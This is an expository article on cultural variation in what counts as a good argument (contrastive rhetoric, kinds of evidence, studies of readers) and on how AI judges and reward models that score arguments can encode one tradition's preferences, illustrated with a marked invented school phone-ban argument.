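# Cultural variation in what counts as a good argument and its effect on AI judges

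## What AI judges do and what makes an argument good

An AI judge is a language model that scores or compares texts. Schools use AI judges to grade essays, and AI companies use them to rank models and provide feedback for training new ones. Many of these texts are arguments, and people disagree about what makes an argument good. Writers in some traditions learn to state their claim firmly in the first lines, while writers in others learn to lead up to it and leave some of the interpretation to the reader. An AI judge that rewards one of these habits will give some writers lower marks than others who offer the same reasons, and models trained on its scores may pick up the habit. Research on whether this happens draws on rhetoric, persuasion experiments, the psychology of reasoning and machine learning.

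### How an AI judge works

The simplest AI judge is an ordinary chat model with a prompt. The prompt contains the text to assess and usually some context, such as the question it answers, a reference answer, or a rubric (a list of criteria with instructions for scoring). The model replies with a score, a label, a ranking or a verdict in words. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) made the first systematic study of the method in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, and prompts today still look much like theirs. In one prompt, for single-text scoring, they instructed the model to act as an impartial judge of one answer, consider its "helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity, and level of detail", explain itself briefly and then give a rating from 1 to 10. In another, for paired comparison, they showed the model two answers to the same question and had it name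 the better one or declare a tie.

Some researchers calculate the score from the model's probabilities instead of using its written reply. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, averaged the digits from 1 to 5, weighting each by the probability the model assigned to it. A model that puts 60 percent on 4 and 40 percent on 3 gives a score of 3.6.

Each method has drawbacks. Single scores can miss small differences, and they may shift when the underlying model changes. With paired comparison, the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of texts, so ten essays make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950. The verdict can also depend on which text comes first. When Zheng and colleagues showed judges two similar answers in both orders, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in 65 percent of cases and an early Claude model in only 24 percent. To correct for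 this, they ran each pair in both orders and counted a win only if the same answer won both times.

Researchers often use the Bradley–Terry model to turn many verdicts on pairs of texts into one ranking. The model gives each text a hidden strength. If two texts have strengths a and b, the chance that the first wins is a / (a + b), so a text twice as strong as its rival should win two of every three comparisons between them. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin, 2026) ranked arguments this way, using AI verdicts.

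The choice of method can also change which answer wins, because a difference in manner that barely affects separate scores can decide a paired comparison. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) prepared responses that followed a set of formatting instructions equally well, then made some of them more assertive, wordier or more flattering. They told the judges to consider only the formatting. Four open models gave equal scores in 85 to 93 percent of cases when they scored each response alone, but declared a tie in only 2 to 7 percent when they saw the two side by side. On a separate set of conversations, adding one of these features to the losing answer reversed about 35 percent of verdicts in paired comparisons, against 9 percent when the judge scored each answer alone.

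A reward model is an AI judge that developers train specifically to score answers. It scores a single text at a time, taking a question and an answer and returning one number. Developers train it on paired comparisons, which record which of two answers somebody preferred. The training pushes the preferred answer's score above the other's, usually by the Bradley–Terry formula with each answer's strength set to e raised to its score. Developers then train a chat model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. *JudgeStealer* (2026) adds that a reward model, unlike a prompted judge, usually gives no explanation and gets its criteria from its training data instead of from a prompt. Anyone can read a rubric and object to it, but people have to infer a reward model's criteria from its scores. If the people who supplied the preferences liked an early thesis, the model can learn that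 taste without anyone having written it down.

The way an AI judge evaluates text tends to depend on what the judgment is for. Essay grading and student feedback need single-text scores, as *RealMath-Eval* (2026) notes, because a student needs a mark rather than a ranking. Developers who rank chat models or collect preferences for training rely on paired comparison. To filter unsafe output, companies can use specialized judges such as Llama Guard, which label a text as safe or unsafe. Researchers also have AI judges score debate speeches, and some propose debate between models as a method of oversight. The stakes differ a good deal, because a skewed essay grade affects one writer, while a skewed training signal affects everyone who uses the resulting model.

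### Agreement with human raters

Researchers usually test an AI judge by comparing its verdicts with those of a group of human raters, called the reference panel. The simplest measure is percentage agreement. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85 percent of paired comparisons, while the experts agreed with one another on 81 percent. These figures exclude ties and pairs on which a judge changed its verdict when the order of the answers was switched. When those cases are counted as ties, the figures fall to 66 and 63 percent, compared with 33 percent for random guessing. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement with the formula (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

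Researchers often use correlations to compare ratings on a scale, but different measures of agreement can rank the same models differently. In *Debatable Intelligence*, Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues (2025) had 23 models rate 631 debate speeches, each already rated by 15 people. The stronger models put the speeches in much the same order as the people did but gave them lower scores. One small Llama model had a higher kappa than a much larger one but a lower rank correlation, because kappa depends on how each rater spreads scores over the scale.

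A more serious difficulty is that an AI judge's measured accuracy can depend on who is on the human panel. Narayanan used 1,600 summaries of news articles that three experts and five crowdworkers had all rated. The same AI judge correlated 0.55 with the experts and 0.04 with the crowdworkers. A single crowdworker's ratings correlated 0.62 with the average of the other four, so the crowdworkers were measuring something consistently. The experts predicted the crowd's ratings no better than the judge did. This is one dataset, and the panels also followed different procedures (the experts saw each other's scores before a second round), so the cause of the split is unknown. With arguments, too, raters who all learned to write in the same way could agree with one another and with the judge, and the resulting figure would look like proof that the judge is accurate.

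Merging the panel's ratings into one label can also hide disagreement among the raters. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) reexamined three software engineering benchmarks. In one, six people had rated the notes programmers attach to code changes, and for nearly half of the notes, the highest and lowest ratings were at least two points apart on a five-point scale. He and colleagues compared each human with the median of the other humans, and the AI judge with the human median. The best judges from the original studies fell below the human baseline overall, and three newer models, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, were not consistently better.

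Most of this checking happens in English. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) found 650 papers on AI judges in the main archive of language-technology research, only 33 of which dealt with several languages or with languages that have little data.

### One argument, written twice

Suppose that a parent wants a school to ban phones. The school and the figures are invented. Version A reads:

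> Our school should ban phones during the school day. There are three reasons. Phones caused half of the interruptions that our teachers recorded last term. When the school across the river began collecting phones at the gate, interruptions there fell by a third. And a parent who needs to reach a child can call the office.

Version B reads:

> We all send our children to the same small school, and we all want them to learn in peace. Last term our teachers recorded the interruptions in their classes, and phones caused half of them. The school across the river began collecting phones at the gate, and interruptions there fell by a third. A parent who needs to reach a child can call the office. Perhaps it would be better if our school banned phones during the school day.

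Which is the better argument? That depends on what "better" means, and there are at least three things it could mean.

A good argument could mean a sound one, where soundness is how much the reasons should raise a reader's belief in the claim if the reader accepts them. Logicians use the word more strictly, for an argument with true premises and a conclusion that must be true if the premises are. *The Shift from Logic to Dialectic in Argumentation Theory* (Ivanova and Gubelmann, 2025) explains why many theorists of argument abandoned that standard. "All cats are mammals, therefore all cats are mammals" meets it but gives nobody a reason to believe anything new. An "organic" sticker on an orange fails it because the sticker could be wrong, yet the sticker is a decent reason to expect less pesticide. In the looser sense, Versions A and B are equally sound because they have the same evidence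 and the same proposal.

The two versions may be only nearly equal. The "perhaps" in Version B weakens the claim, and one neighbouring school is thin evidence, so a strict reader could hold that B's wording fits its evidence better. Hedging changes a claim's content as well as its style. If an experiment changes order and hedging together, researchers cannot tell which one affected the score.

"Better" could also mean more persuasive. An argument's persuasiveness is how much it changes its audience's beliefs, which can only be measured by asking people what they think before and after. Which version is more persuasive could depend on the reader. Parents who dislike the idea of a ban might stop at A's first line but follow B to the end, while a head teacher with forty letters to read might never reach B's last line.

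"Good" could also mean well made by the rhetorical norms of some community, meaning its expectations about how to order, phrase and support an argument. BCcampus' *Order of the Components*, a chapter for Canadian college students, puts the thesis in the last sentence or two of the introduction. Macmillan's *Organizing an argument*, from an American handbook, advises students to state the conclusion "in the strongest way possible". By this advice, version A is better written. But the same handbook also teaches Rogerian argument, named after the psychologist Carl Rogers, who thought people should understand the other side's perspective before they enter a dispute. Version B is closer to this approach because it opens on common ground. So the norm can change with the occasion even within one tradition.

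### How rubrics mix the three senses

The standard scheme for argument quality in computing research comes from Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues (2017), in *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language*, who surveyed theories from Aristotle onwards and sorted them under three headings:

| Quality | What it means | Its parts |
|---|---|---|
| Logical (cogency) | The premises are acceptable, relevant and sufficient for the conclusion | Acceptability, relevance and sufficiency of the premises |
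| Rhetorical (effectiveness) | The argument persuades its target audience | Credibility, emotional appeal, clarity, appropriateness, arrangement |
| Dialectical (reasonableness) | The argument helps to resolve the issue in a way the audience can accept | Acceptability to the whole audience, relevance to a resolution, rebuttal of foreseeable objections |

Logical quality is close to soundness, and rhetorical quality is persuasiveness by definition. A community's norms have no separate row, but they affect parts of the other qualities. Arrangement, for instance, means presenting "the issue, the arguments, and its conclusion in the right order". Taken literally, this puts the conclusion last, which favours Version B, but a rater who learned from the Canadian chapter would favour Version A. Clarity includes not straying from the issue, which could count against B's opening sentence. Even dialectical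 quality includes whether the audience accepts the way an author states the arguments.

Raters have trouble distinguishing the qualities. Wachsmuth and colleagues had three annotators score 320 short texts from debate websites. Logical and rhetorical quality correlated at 0.81, and each of the three main qualities correlated with the overall score at between 0.81 and 0.86. Agreement between the annotators was moderate at best, and lower for clarity, appropriateness and arrangement than for the logical dimensions. The correlations may be high because good reasoners also write well, but Ivanova and Gubelmann suspect that annotators confuse the qualities. In a later dataset whose two annotators used the same scheme, they found that one gave identical scores for logic, rhetoric and dialectic on 55 percent of the texts and the other on 75 percent. In a third dataset, where different crowdworkers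 could judge the different qualities, the three verdicts matched on only 24 percent of pairs. They acknowledge that this comparison is not conclusive, since different people disagree for other reasons too. Their theoretical objection seems stronger. Dialectical quality depends on an audience, and the annotators saw arguments without one, so each may have imagined their own.

Working rubrics mix the senses even more freely. Achievement First, an American school network, treats organization as "a crucial aspect of argumentation" and scores whether ideas flow smoothly. A sample prompt in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has the judge give a single score for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity together. Sternlicht and colleagues adopted a single statement for their raters and models to score, that the text "is a good opening speech for supporting the topic". A teacher has good reason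 to care about organization, and a debate coach about delivery. But if a judge gives Version A a 4 and Version B a 3 on such a scale, the scores don't show whether B has weaker reasons, convinces its readers less or puts its thesis in an unexpected place.

A judge can instead score each quality separately. Ocampo and colleagues had 12 open models compare pairs of arguments on logical, rhetorical and dialectical quality separately. The best model reached a kappa of 0.49 with human verdicts. The models were much more consistent with themselves than with the human verdicts, changing at most 7.75 percent of their labels over three runs. But each human verdict came from a single crowdworker, so we don't know what kappa a second human would have reached.

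### Culture, nationality and language

*Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025) predicts that raters will disagree about what makes an argument good, even on points of logic, because their life experiences and values differ. One source of these differences is culture, which here means the habits and expectations that people learn by living and going to school in a community. Culture is easy to confuse with nationality (citizenship), first language (the one a writer grew up with), and the language of the text.

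Suppose a Singaporean grew up speaking Tamil, went to school in English and now writes reports in English for a firm in Germany. Her habits of argument may owe most to her English-language schooling or to her employer, but none of the labels for her first language, her nationality or the language of her text would reveal that on its own.

Studies often use one of these as a stand-in for another, mostly because first language and country are easier to record than a writer's training in argument. This can mislead. If a researcher translates Version A into Korean, the thesis still comes first, so a change in score reflects the language of the text rather than Korean habits of argument. If a researcher sorts English essays by first language, any difference in structure is mixed with differences in grammar and vocabulary. Grouping raters by country combines people with quite different schooling.

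Wachsmuth and colleagues describe an older project in which Persing and Ng scored the "argument strength" of 1,000 student essays by learners of English, based on how many readers each essay would persuade. A low score could reflect weak reasons, awkward English, a structure the raters did not expect or some mix of these, and the score alone cannot separate them. Versions A and B avoid part of this problem, since both are in fluent English and give the same evidence.

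## Directness and structure in different writing traditions

The idea that each language has its own way of ordering an argument also came from learners' essays. Robert Kaplan, a linguist at the University of Southern California, proposed it in *Cultural Thought Patterns in Inter-Cultural Education* (1966). The paper founded contrastive rhetoric, the study of how writing conventions differ between languages and cultures. Its best-known claim is that English writers go straight to the point while East Asian writers circle around it. Later research has cast doubt on that claim about writers but has found some differences in what readers expect.

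### Kaplan's five diagrams

Kaplan began with foreign students at American universities who could write correct English sentences but still handed in papers that drew comments such as "Lacks organization" or "The material is all here, but it seems somehow out of focus". He thought these comments were fair, and argued that the papers looked out of focus because the students followed an order of thought that native readers of English did not expect.

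Over two years he gathered about 700 compositions that foreign students had written in English. He dropped the language groups with too few essays and kept 598: 129 by speakers of Semitic languages (all but three of them Arabic speakers), 381 by speakers of East and Southeast Asian languages, and 88 by speakers of Romance languages. He then described five kinds of paragraph and drew a small diagram for each.

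| Kaplan's label | Diagram | His description of the paragraph | Examples he printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | Straight line | A topic statement, then its subdivisions with examples | A paragraph by the historian Macaulay |
| Semitic | Line going back and forth | Parallel clauses, joined by words like "and" and "but" | Bible verses and two essays by Arabic speakers |
| Oriental | Spiral | Views of the subject from several sides, never directly | One essay by a Korean speaker |
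| Romance | Jagged line | Freedom to digress | A translated passage of French philosophy, and one essay each by a French and a Spanish speaker |
| Russian | Jagged line, partly dotted | Long sentences full of asides | One translated article |

Kaplan's evidence is thin. He did not report how many of the 598 essays fitted each pattern. His English sample was by a famous Victorian historian, but he compared it with learners' class exercises. He had discarded the only essay by a Russian student, so he based the Russian diagram on a translation. In a footnote, he explained that "Oriental" meant Chinese and Korean but not Japanese, although Japanese students had written 135 of the essays, more than any other group. The single Korean example came from a student whose English, Kaplan admitted, was weaker than that of the Arabic speakers he quoted. He ruled out weak abstract thinking as the reason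 the essay wandered, because the student was majoring in mathematics, but he had no similar way to rule out poor English.

Kaplan was more careful in his text than in his drawings. He acknowledged that an English paragraph could put its examples before its general statement, that Ezra Pound wrote in circles and that William Faulkner digressed wildly. He said the English order was neither better nor worse than others and asked for much more accurate descriptions. Yet he concluded that "each language and each culture has a paragraph order unique to itself", which is far more than a handful of sample paragraphs can support.

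Kaplan came to agree, at least in part. His later chapter *Contrastive Rhetoric* calls the earliest work "significantly flawed" because it compared students writing in a second language with professionals writing in their first, ignored differences between genres and assumed that English had one general structure. He still maintained that writing teachers can identify students' first languages from the structure of their English texts "with astonishing accuracy". He gave no figures to support this claim, and grammar and spelling could also help teachers identify the language.

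### Who connects the ideas

In the 1980s John Hinds, an American linguist who worked on Japanese, asked how much of the work of connecting ideas falls to the writer and how much to the reader. He called English writer-responsible, meaning that if readers get lost, the writer should have supplied clearer transitions and more remarks about where the text is going. He called Japanese reader-responsible because its readers expect to work out more of the connections themselves. *Whose Job Is It to Make "Good" Writing?*, a Howard Community College chapter for American students, gives the example of a science paper on climate change. English readers would expect the writer to explain what climate change is before making a point about it. Chinese or Japanese readers, according to the chapter, might feel a bit insulted by the explanation.

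Hinds also tried to show how Japanese readers manage with less help from the writer, in texts that seem incoherent to English readers. According to Rinnert's summary in *Culturally Influenced Communication Patterns* (1995), Japanese readers rely heavily on the title to learn a text's purpose, and they accept a summary statement in the middle with further support after it. Hinds thought that English readers usually expect a writer to convince them of a position, whereas readers of Japanese, Korean, Chinese and Thai more often expect a set of loosely related observations that they can weigh for themselves. For such readers, a firm thesis in the first line would come too early and leave them too little to weigh.

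People often confuse the order of an argument with who is responsible for connecting its parts, the writer or the reader. A writer can hold back the thesis until the last line and still mark every step toward it, or open with the thesis and leave readers to guess how the evidence relates to it.

The usual example of a Japanese way to structure writing is *ki-sho-ten-ketsu*, a four-part pattern that came from Chinese poetry. Tofugu, a website about Japan and its language, explains it with a verse by the poet Sanyo Rai. *Ki* introduces the subject, the daughters of Itoya in Osaka. *Sho* develops it by giving their ages, sixteen and fourteen. *Ten* turns to something that seems unrelated, warriors killing their enemies with bows and arrows. *Ketsu* connects the turn to the beginning by saying that the daughters kill with their eyes. A reader new to the form could easily take the third line for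 a mistake until they read the last one.

The argument for banning phones at school could also follow this structure. The writer would introduce the school in *ki* and add the teachers' record of interruptions in *sho*. In *ten*, the writer might leave the subject to describe the parents' childhood, when a forgotten lunch meant a call to the office. In *ketsu*, the writer would then point out that the office still has a telephone, so perhaps the children can do without theirs. A teacher who grades essays on staying on topic would probably mark down the third part, even though the conclusion depends on it.

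However, a pattern that works in verse and four-panel comics does not necessarily govern how people argue. Rinnert says only that Japanese writers are "perhaps unconsciously" influenced by it. The pattern is also not confined to particular languages. Connor (2002), in *New Directions in Contrastive Rhetoric*, describes a study in which Ron and Suzanne Scollon compared coverage of one news story in 14 newspapers from Hong Kong and mainland China, four of them in English. They found the Chinese version of the four-part pattern in both languages, along with articles that put the main point first and others that put it last.

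### Reasons before requests in Chinese

The linguist Andy Kirkpatrick made a narrower claim about Chinese. He found that writers of Mandarin letters of request tended to greet the reader, give their reasons, and then make their request. He connected this order with a more general preference in Chinese for putting "because" before "therefore". His evidence avoids the main weakness in Kaplan's, since the letter writers were using their own language for a real purpose.

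Connor reports that Kong later found a similar pattern in business letters. Kong compared request letters in Chinese from Hong Kong companies with English letters by native speakers and by Cantonese speakers. The Chinese letters delayed the request and justified it throughout, while the native speakers' letters were more direct. Kong attributed the difference to the relationship between the firms, with English-speaking correspondents treating a routine request as an exchange of information between busy equals and Chinese writers taking more care to show deference.

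If that is right, Chinese writers should be more direct when they need to show less deference, and there is some sign of this. Zhu examined 20 sales letters from mainland China and found that they had a linear structure. Requests also differ from essays because the reader can refuse, which may embarrass both sides. People who delay asking for a favour may not mind an early thesis in an essay.

### What happens when the same people write in both languages

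Kaplan's critics first objected to his drawing conclusions about writers' cultures from their essays in English. A learner's essay may be loosely organized because it follows a pattern from home, because the writer lacks the English for smooth transitions, or because the writer never had a lesson in composition. Bernard Mohan and Winnie Au-Yeung Lo, who made this argument in 1985, found no general preference for indirectness in Chinese prose or in Chinese advice on composition. They attributed students' difficulties partly to English lessons in Hong Kong that concentrated on correct sentences.

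In *Comparing L1 and L2 organizational patterns in the argumentative writing*, Hirose (2003) compared essays that the same Japanese students, all English majors, wrote in Japanese and English. Most put their claim before their reasons in both languages, though less often in Japanese. A student's summary on a course blog, *Article review Hirose (2003)* (2019), reports that only three of the 15 students put the claim after the reasons, the inductive order that Hinds had considered typical of Japanese. It also reports that students' organization scores in one language did not significantly predict their scores in the other. But with 15 students, a correlation has to exceed about 0.5 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate link.

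Hirose's students may have learned in Japanese lessons to state their claim early, or they may have carried the habit back from English. Kobayashi and Rinnert, in *Task Response and Text Construction across L1 and L2 Writing*, point out that her study could not show which. To look more closely at training, they recruited 28 first-year students with similar levels of English. Nine had taken intensive essay training in both languages for university entrance exams, seven in Japanese only, seven in English only and five in neither. Each student wrote one essay in Japanese and, in a later session, one in English. The topics were whether to live at home or alone and whether to travel in a group or alone. Students only had to say what they thought, so they could argue for one side or discuss both.

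In Japanese, ten students wrote a pure exposition, such as a comparison of advantages and disadvantages, and five argued for one side. In English, three wrote an exposition and 13 argued for a side. The rest mixed the two or wrote personal reflections. The shift was largest among students who had trained only in English, where five of the seven argued for a side in English and none did in Japanese. Their training explains much of this, because English exam courses had taught students to take a clear position and state it at the beginning, while Japanese courses had stressed clarity and originality.

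When these students argued for a side, they usually stated their position at both the beginning and the end, whichever language they were writing in. So the language affected whether they took a side more than where they stated it. The groups were small and everyone wrote in Japanese first, so practice may explain some of the change. Still, these essays do not fit well with the idea that Japanese speakers use the same fixed order of argument in every language.

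Other evidence also points to schooling. Kobayashi and Rinnert cite an experiment by Berman in Iceland, where secondary school students took 14 classes in persuasive writing, in either Icelandic or English. The classes had equally marked effects on their essays in both languages. Watanabe found that Japanese children tended to describe pictures in the order of events, while North American children more often reorganized them by cause and effect, and she attributed the difference to how their schools taught them to write. Not all Japanese schools teach indirectness. Ryuko Kubota and Ling Shi found in 2005 that the Japanese junior high school textbooks they examined taught students to begin an opinion essay with their claim, support it with details and generally restate it at the end, which is advice a Canadian writing teacher would find familiar.

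### Variation, change and stereotypes

European writing traditions also differ in directness. In Connor's survey, Finnish writers put their main point later than native English speakers did and wrote fewer remarks to guide the reader, across several genres including research articles and grant proposals. Comparisons of Polish and English academic articles found the English ones more direct and assertive. Putting the main point late is evidently not specific to Asian writing, and English may be the unusual case in some of these comparisons.

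Arabic fits the old scheme even less well. The translation scholar Basil Hatim argued that Arabic writers often state a thesis, support it and conclude, while Western writers more often begin with a view they then argue against. By that description, Arabic writers state their own claim sooner. Connor notes that Hatim defended Arabic argument against crude descriptions but ended up generalizing about it himself.

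Conventions also change. Connor and a colleague studied job application letters by Finnish, Flemish and American writers over ten years and found that the groups' letters grew more alike. Connor speculates that global business may be producing a common form for such letters.

The sharpest criticism concerned stereotyping. In the 1990s Ruth Spack objected to labelling students by their first languages, and Vivian Zamel objected to treating cultures as "discrete, discontinuous, and predictable". Kubota argued that contrasting a direct West with an indirect East encouraged people to think Western writing was superior. Paul Kei Matsuda complained that the theory left writers no decisions of their own, as if their first language determined how they organized a text.

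In her reply, Connor agrees that the field often treated national cultures as uniform, and gives her own earlier definition of culture as an example. But she denies that researchers attributed every difference to the first language, saying they had also considered national culture, schooling, academic discipline, genre and mismatches between what writers and readers expected. She also cites the linguist Deborah Tannen's warning that ignoring cultural differences leads to misreading, and so to another kind of discrimination. Connor later adopted the name "intercultural rhetoric" for this broader approach, which studies particular writers and readers in particular situations.

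This answers the charge of stereotyping fairly well. But if any of six causes might explain the shape of a text, we can infer little from the writer's first language alone, which is much of what the critics were saying. The practical part of Connor's defence is more persuasive. She and her colleagues ran workshops for Finnish scientists who were applying in English for European Union grants. The scientists needed to know what their readers expected, whatever had caused those expectations. The team taught a Western style of proposal based on Anglo-American models, but then noticed that the people rating the proposals were scientists from all over the Union, few of whom had English as a first language. The standard they applied seemed to be turning into something new, which Connor calls a "Eurorhetoric".

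### How readers rate different structures

Connor reinterprets Kaplan's straight line as showing what English speakers find coherent, whether or not they write that way. This claim about readers matters more for AI judges than a claim about writers would, because judges read the arguments they assess. Hiroe Kobayashi and Carol Rinnert tested it in Japan in an experiment first presented in 1993 and published in 1996.

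The researchers prepared an American and a Japanese version of two student essays, one on the disadvantages of television and one comparing cars with bicycles. The American pattern states the main point in the introduction and returns to it in the conclusion. The Japanese pattern introduces the topic without a specific point of view, connects paragraphs more loosely and ends without a strong position. Each version came in four forms, for a total of 16 texts. One form was clean, one had 25 typical errors of grammar and vocabulary, one had sentences out of order within paragraphs, and one had both problems.

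In *The Relative Influence of Language Use Errors and Coherence Breaks*, Kobayashi had 465 readers each rate one essay on each topic for content, clarity and five other qualities, on ten-point scales. The readers were 127 Japanese students with no university instruction in English writing, 128 with at least a semester of it, 104 Japanese teachers of English and 106 native-English teachers.

Over all the readers, the choice of American or Japanese pattern had no significant effect. Errors did. These are the average scores, with both patterns combined:

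| Form of the essay | Content | Clarity |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 7.13 | 8.06 |
| Sentences out of order | 6.73 | 7.37 |
| Grammar and vocabulary errors | 6.43 | 6.89 |
| Both problems | 6.20 | 6.42 |

The errors lowered the scores for content even though the content was the same. Teachers reacted more strongly than students. On the television essay, native-English teachers gave the version with neither problem 8.42 for clarity and the version with both 5.16. A learner's essay may therefore get a low mark for its ideas because of its grammar.

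The groups disagreed somewhat about structure, which the overall result does not show. Rinnert reports that, for the television essay, students without writing instruction tended to prefer the Japanese pattern and native-English teachers the American one, while the other two groups fell in between. In their comments, some of the untrained students called the American version one-sided and thought it redundant to state the main point in both the introduction and the conclusion. Native-English teachers, along with many Japanese teachers and trained students, criticized the Japanese version for having no thesis in the introduction and taking no stand at the end.

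For the essay on cars and bicycles, however, the native-English teachers rated the Japanese version higher. Kobayashi suggests that they noticed its linking words and vivid vocabulary, which the Japanese teachers may have missed. If so, the two versions differed in wording as well as structure. They also differed in their claims. One Japanese version of this essay concludes that nobody can say which vehicle is better because it depends on a person's lifestyle and needs. A teacher might mark that down for not stating a thesis early or for not having one at all. The experiment cannot separate these reasons, so it tests several writing habits together and provides weaker evidence about the effect of order alone.

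Readers' training seems to matter as well as their first language. Rinnert and Kobayashi's *Differing Perceptions of EFL Writing among Readers in Japan* (2001) analyzed ratings and comments from 465 readers. Inexperienced students attended mostly to content, while experienced students and Japanese teachers cared more about clarity, logical connections and organization, and their views were closer to those of native-English teachers. Rinnert and Kobayashi infer that Japanese readers gradually come to prefer many features of English writing. That is plausible, but they compared different people at different stages instead of following the same people over time, and those who already liked the English style may have been more likely to study or teach it.

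Native readers also differ from one another. Shi, Wang and Wen review earlier studies which found that native speakers' experience with a writer's culture biased them for or against the writing, and that readers who knew several languages valued different styles. Most of the teachers in Kobayashi and Rinnert's experiment worked at colleges in Japan, so they may have been more used to Japanese writing habits than teachers outside Japan would be. *The Transfer of L1 Rhetoric in L2 Texts*, a study of paragraphs by Japanese writers, found a clearer preference among native readers. They gave higher ratings to paragraphs that opened with a topic sentence and used phrases such as "for example", and lower ratings to those that left the topic implicit. But the paragraphs were by different writers, and those who organized their English in the expected way may also have written better English.

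### Which claims survive

The evidence contradicts Kaplan's claim that every language has its own paragraph order. Many Japanese students put the thesis first when writing in Japanese, and writers of Chinese use several orders even for the same news story. Hinds's distinction describes certain kinds of text, and readers who are used to them, better than it describes whole languages. The Finnish studies provide some of its best support, since they found a late main point and sparse guidance in several genres. Kirkpatrick's finding that reasons come first seems sound for Chinese requests.

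The claim that holds up best is a modest one, that readers with different training can disagree about the same essay in ways that vary with the topic. Their disagreement involves several habits that the word "directness" tends to lump together: stating the thesis early, repeating it, signposting the steps and taking a side at all. Version B of the phone argument delays its thesis but takes a side, so the complaints about the Japanese essays only partly apply to it. Researchers who check an AI judge against a reference panel would benefit from recording how the raters learned to write, because first language alone is a poor guide to their preferences.

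## Expert opinion, statistics and examples as evidence

Versions A and B of the phone argument present the same evidence in a different order. Readers can disagree as much about which evidence is convincing as about where the thesis belongs. One parent may trust a professor over any survey, while another asks whether the professor is an expert on the topic. Since the early 2000s, the communication researcher Jos Hornikx and several colleagues have tested whether such preferences differ between countries. In most of the countries they studied, good evidence convinced people more than poor evidence did. But the effect was small, and nobody has satisfactorily explained why it was absent in the other countries.

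### Four kinds of evidence

*Cultural Differences In The Persuasiveness Of Normatively Strong And Normatively Weak Expert Evidence* (Hornikx, 2006) uses Hoeken and Hustinx's scheme to sort evidence into four types. The invented examples below all support the claim that banning phones reduces interruptions in class.

| Type | What it consists of | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Anecdotal | One case | Interruptions fell by a third at the school across the river after it began collecting phones |
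| Statistical | Numbers from many cases | Interruptions fell at 78 of the 100 schools that banned phones |
| Causal | An explanation of why the claim would hold | A buzzing phone distracts everyone who sits near it |
| Expert | Confirmation by an expert | A professor of education says that bans reduce interruptions |

The school across the river counts as an anecdote even though its result is a number, because it is only one school. The professor's statement probably depends on statistics or an explanation that the reader never sees. A reader who accepts it trusts that the professor has looked at something better than an anecdote.

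Hornikx's review of earlier experiments concluded that statistical and causal evidence persuade people more than anecdotes do, but few researchers had tested expert evidence. Hoeken and Hustinx were the first to test all four types together, and found expert evidence as persuasive as statistical and causal evidence, and more persuasive than anecdotes.

Participants in these experiments judge how probable a factual claim is, which is only part of most real arguments. *Cultural Influence On The Relative Occurrence Of Evidence Types* (2002) points out that brochures and advertisements generally recommend an action because of its good consequences. To accept a ban, a parent would have to believe that it reduces interruptions and also care enough about interruptions to put up with it, and the experiments measure only the belief.

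### When an expert's word is a good reason

The philosopher Douglas Walton distinguished two kinds of authority. An administrative authority has the right to give orders or make binding rulings because of an office. A cognitive authority knows a field well enough that others have reason to give special weight to what the expert says about it. The head teacher of the invented school can ban phones, but having that power doesn't show that bans reduce interruptions. A psychologist who studies attention might be able to help with that question but has no power over the rule. Some people hold both kinds of authority, such as a health minister who trained as a doctor, and listeners may then lose track of which kind they are responding to.

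An expert's opinion is evidence for a factual claim only if the expert has cognitive authority. Hornikx takes criteria from argumentation theory, by which the evidence is strong if the expert is credible and reliable and the expert's field matches the field of the claim. The match between fields matters most in the experiments because Hornikx varied it. A professor's opinion is informative because of what the professor has studied. Outside that field the professor knows less, so a reader who is impressed by the title will give the opinion too much weight. The French communication scholar Breton argued that experts influence opinion on issues far from their own field.

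An expert's opinion can have some value even when the
topic is outside their field. A professor of linguistics may have read the research on school phones and be better at judging it than most parents. The "weak" expert evidence in these experiments is weaker than the alternative, but readers can reasonably give it some weight.

### French and Dutch students

Most research on culture and reasoning compares East Asia with the West. The psychologist Richard Nisbett expected no such differences among Western cultures, because they share a Greek inheritance. *Cultural differences in the persuasiveness of evidence types and evidence quality* (Hornikx and Hoeken, 2007) tested that expectation in France and the Netherlands with two experiments of 600 participants each.

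The first experiment compared the four types of evidence. Dutch participants found experts less persuasive than statistics, about as persuasive as explanations and more persuasive than anecdotes. French participants found experts as persuasive as statistics and more persuasive than explanations and anecdotes. Hornikx and Hoeken linked this difference to power distance, a measure by the social psychologist Geert Hofstede of how far the less powerful members of a society expect and accept inequality. France scores much higher than the Netherlands on this measure, but the difference in persuasion was smaller than expected from the scores.

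All the experts in that experiment had a relevant field. The second experiment tested whether the gap grows when the professor has the right title but the wrong field, as it should if French readers respond to status. As Hornikx describes it, 300 students in each country read 20 claims, such as that waiters who repeat an order word for word get higher tips, and rated how probable each one was on a five-point scale. Ten claims were fillers. Of the other ten, each student saw two supported by a professor in a relevant field, two by a professor in an irrelevant field, two by strong statistics, two by weak statistics and two with no evidence. Across five versions of the booklet, every claim appeared in all five conditions.

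Hornikx used the claims without evidence as a baseline and defined the persuasiveness of a piece of evidence as the rating of a claim with that evidence minus its rating without it. This removes a problem in many comparisons between countries, since French students might find a claim more plausible than Dutch students do before reading any evidence for it.

Hornikx created the irrelevant professors by moving fields of expertise from one claim to another. A researcher in retail marketing is a relevant expert on whether slow music raises a supermarket's turnover, but would be an irrelevant one on whether computer games improve people's sense of direction. Each field appeared as both relevant and irrelevant expertise, so a field's general prestige could not explain the result. The strong statistical evidence reported an effect in, for instance, 78 percent of 314 people, and the weak evidence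 in 35 percent of 46.

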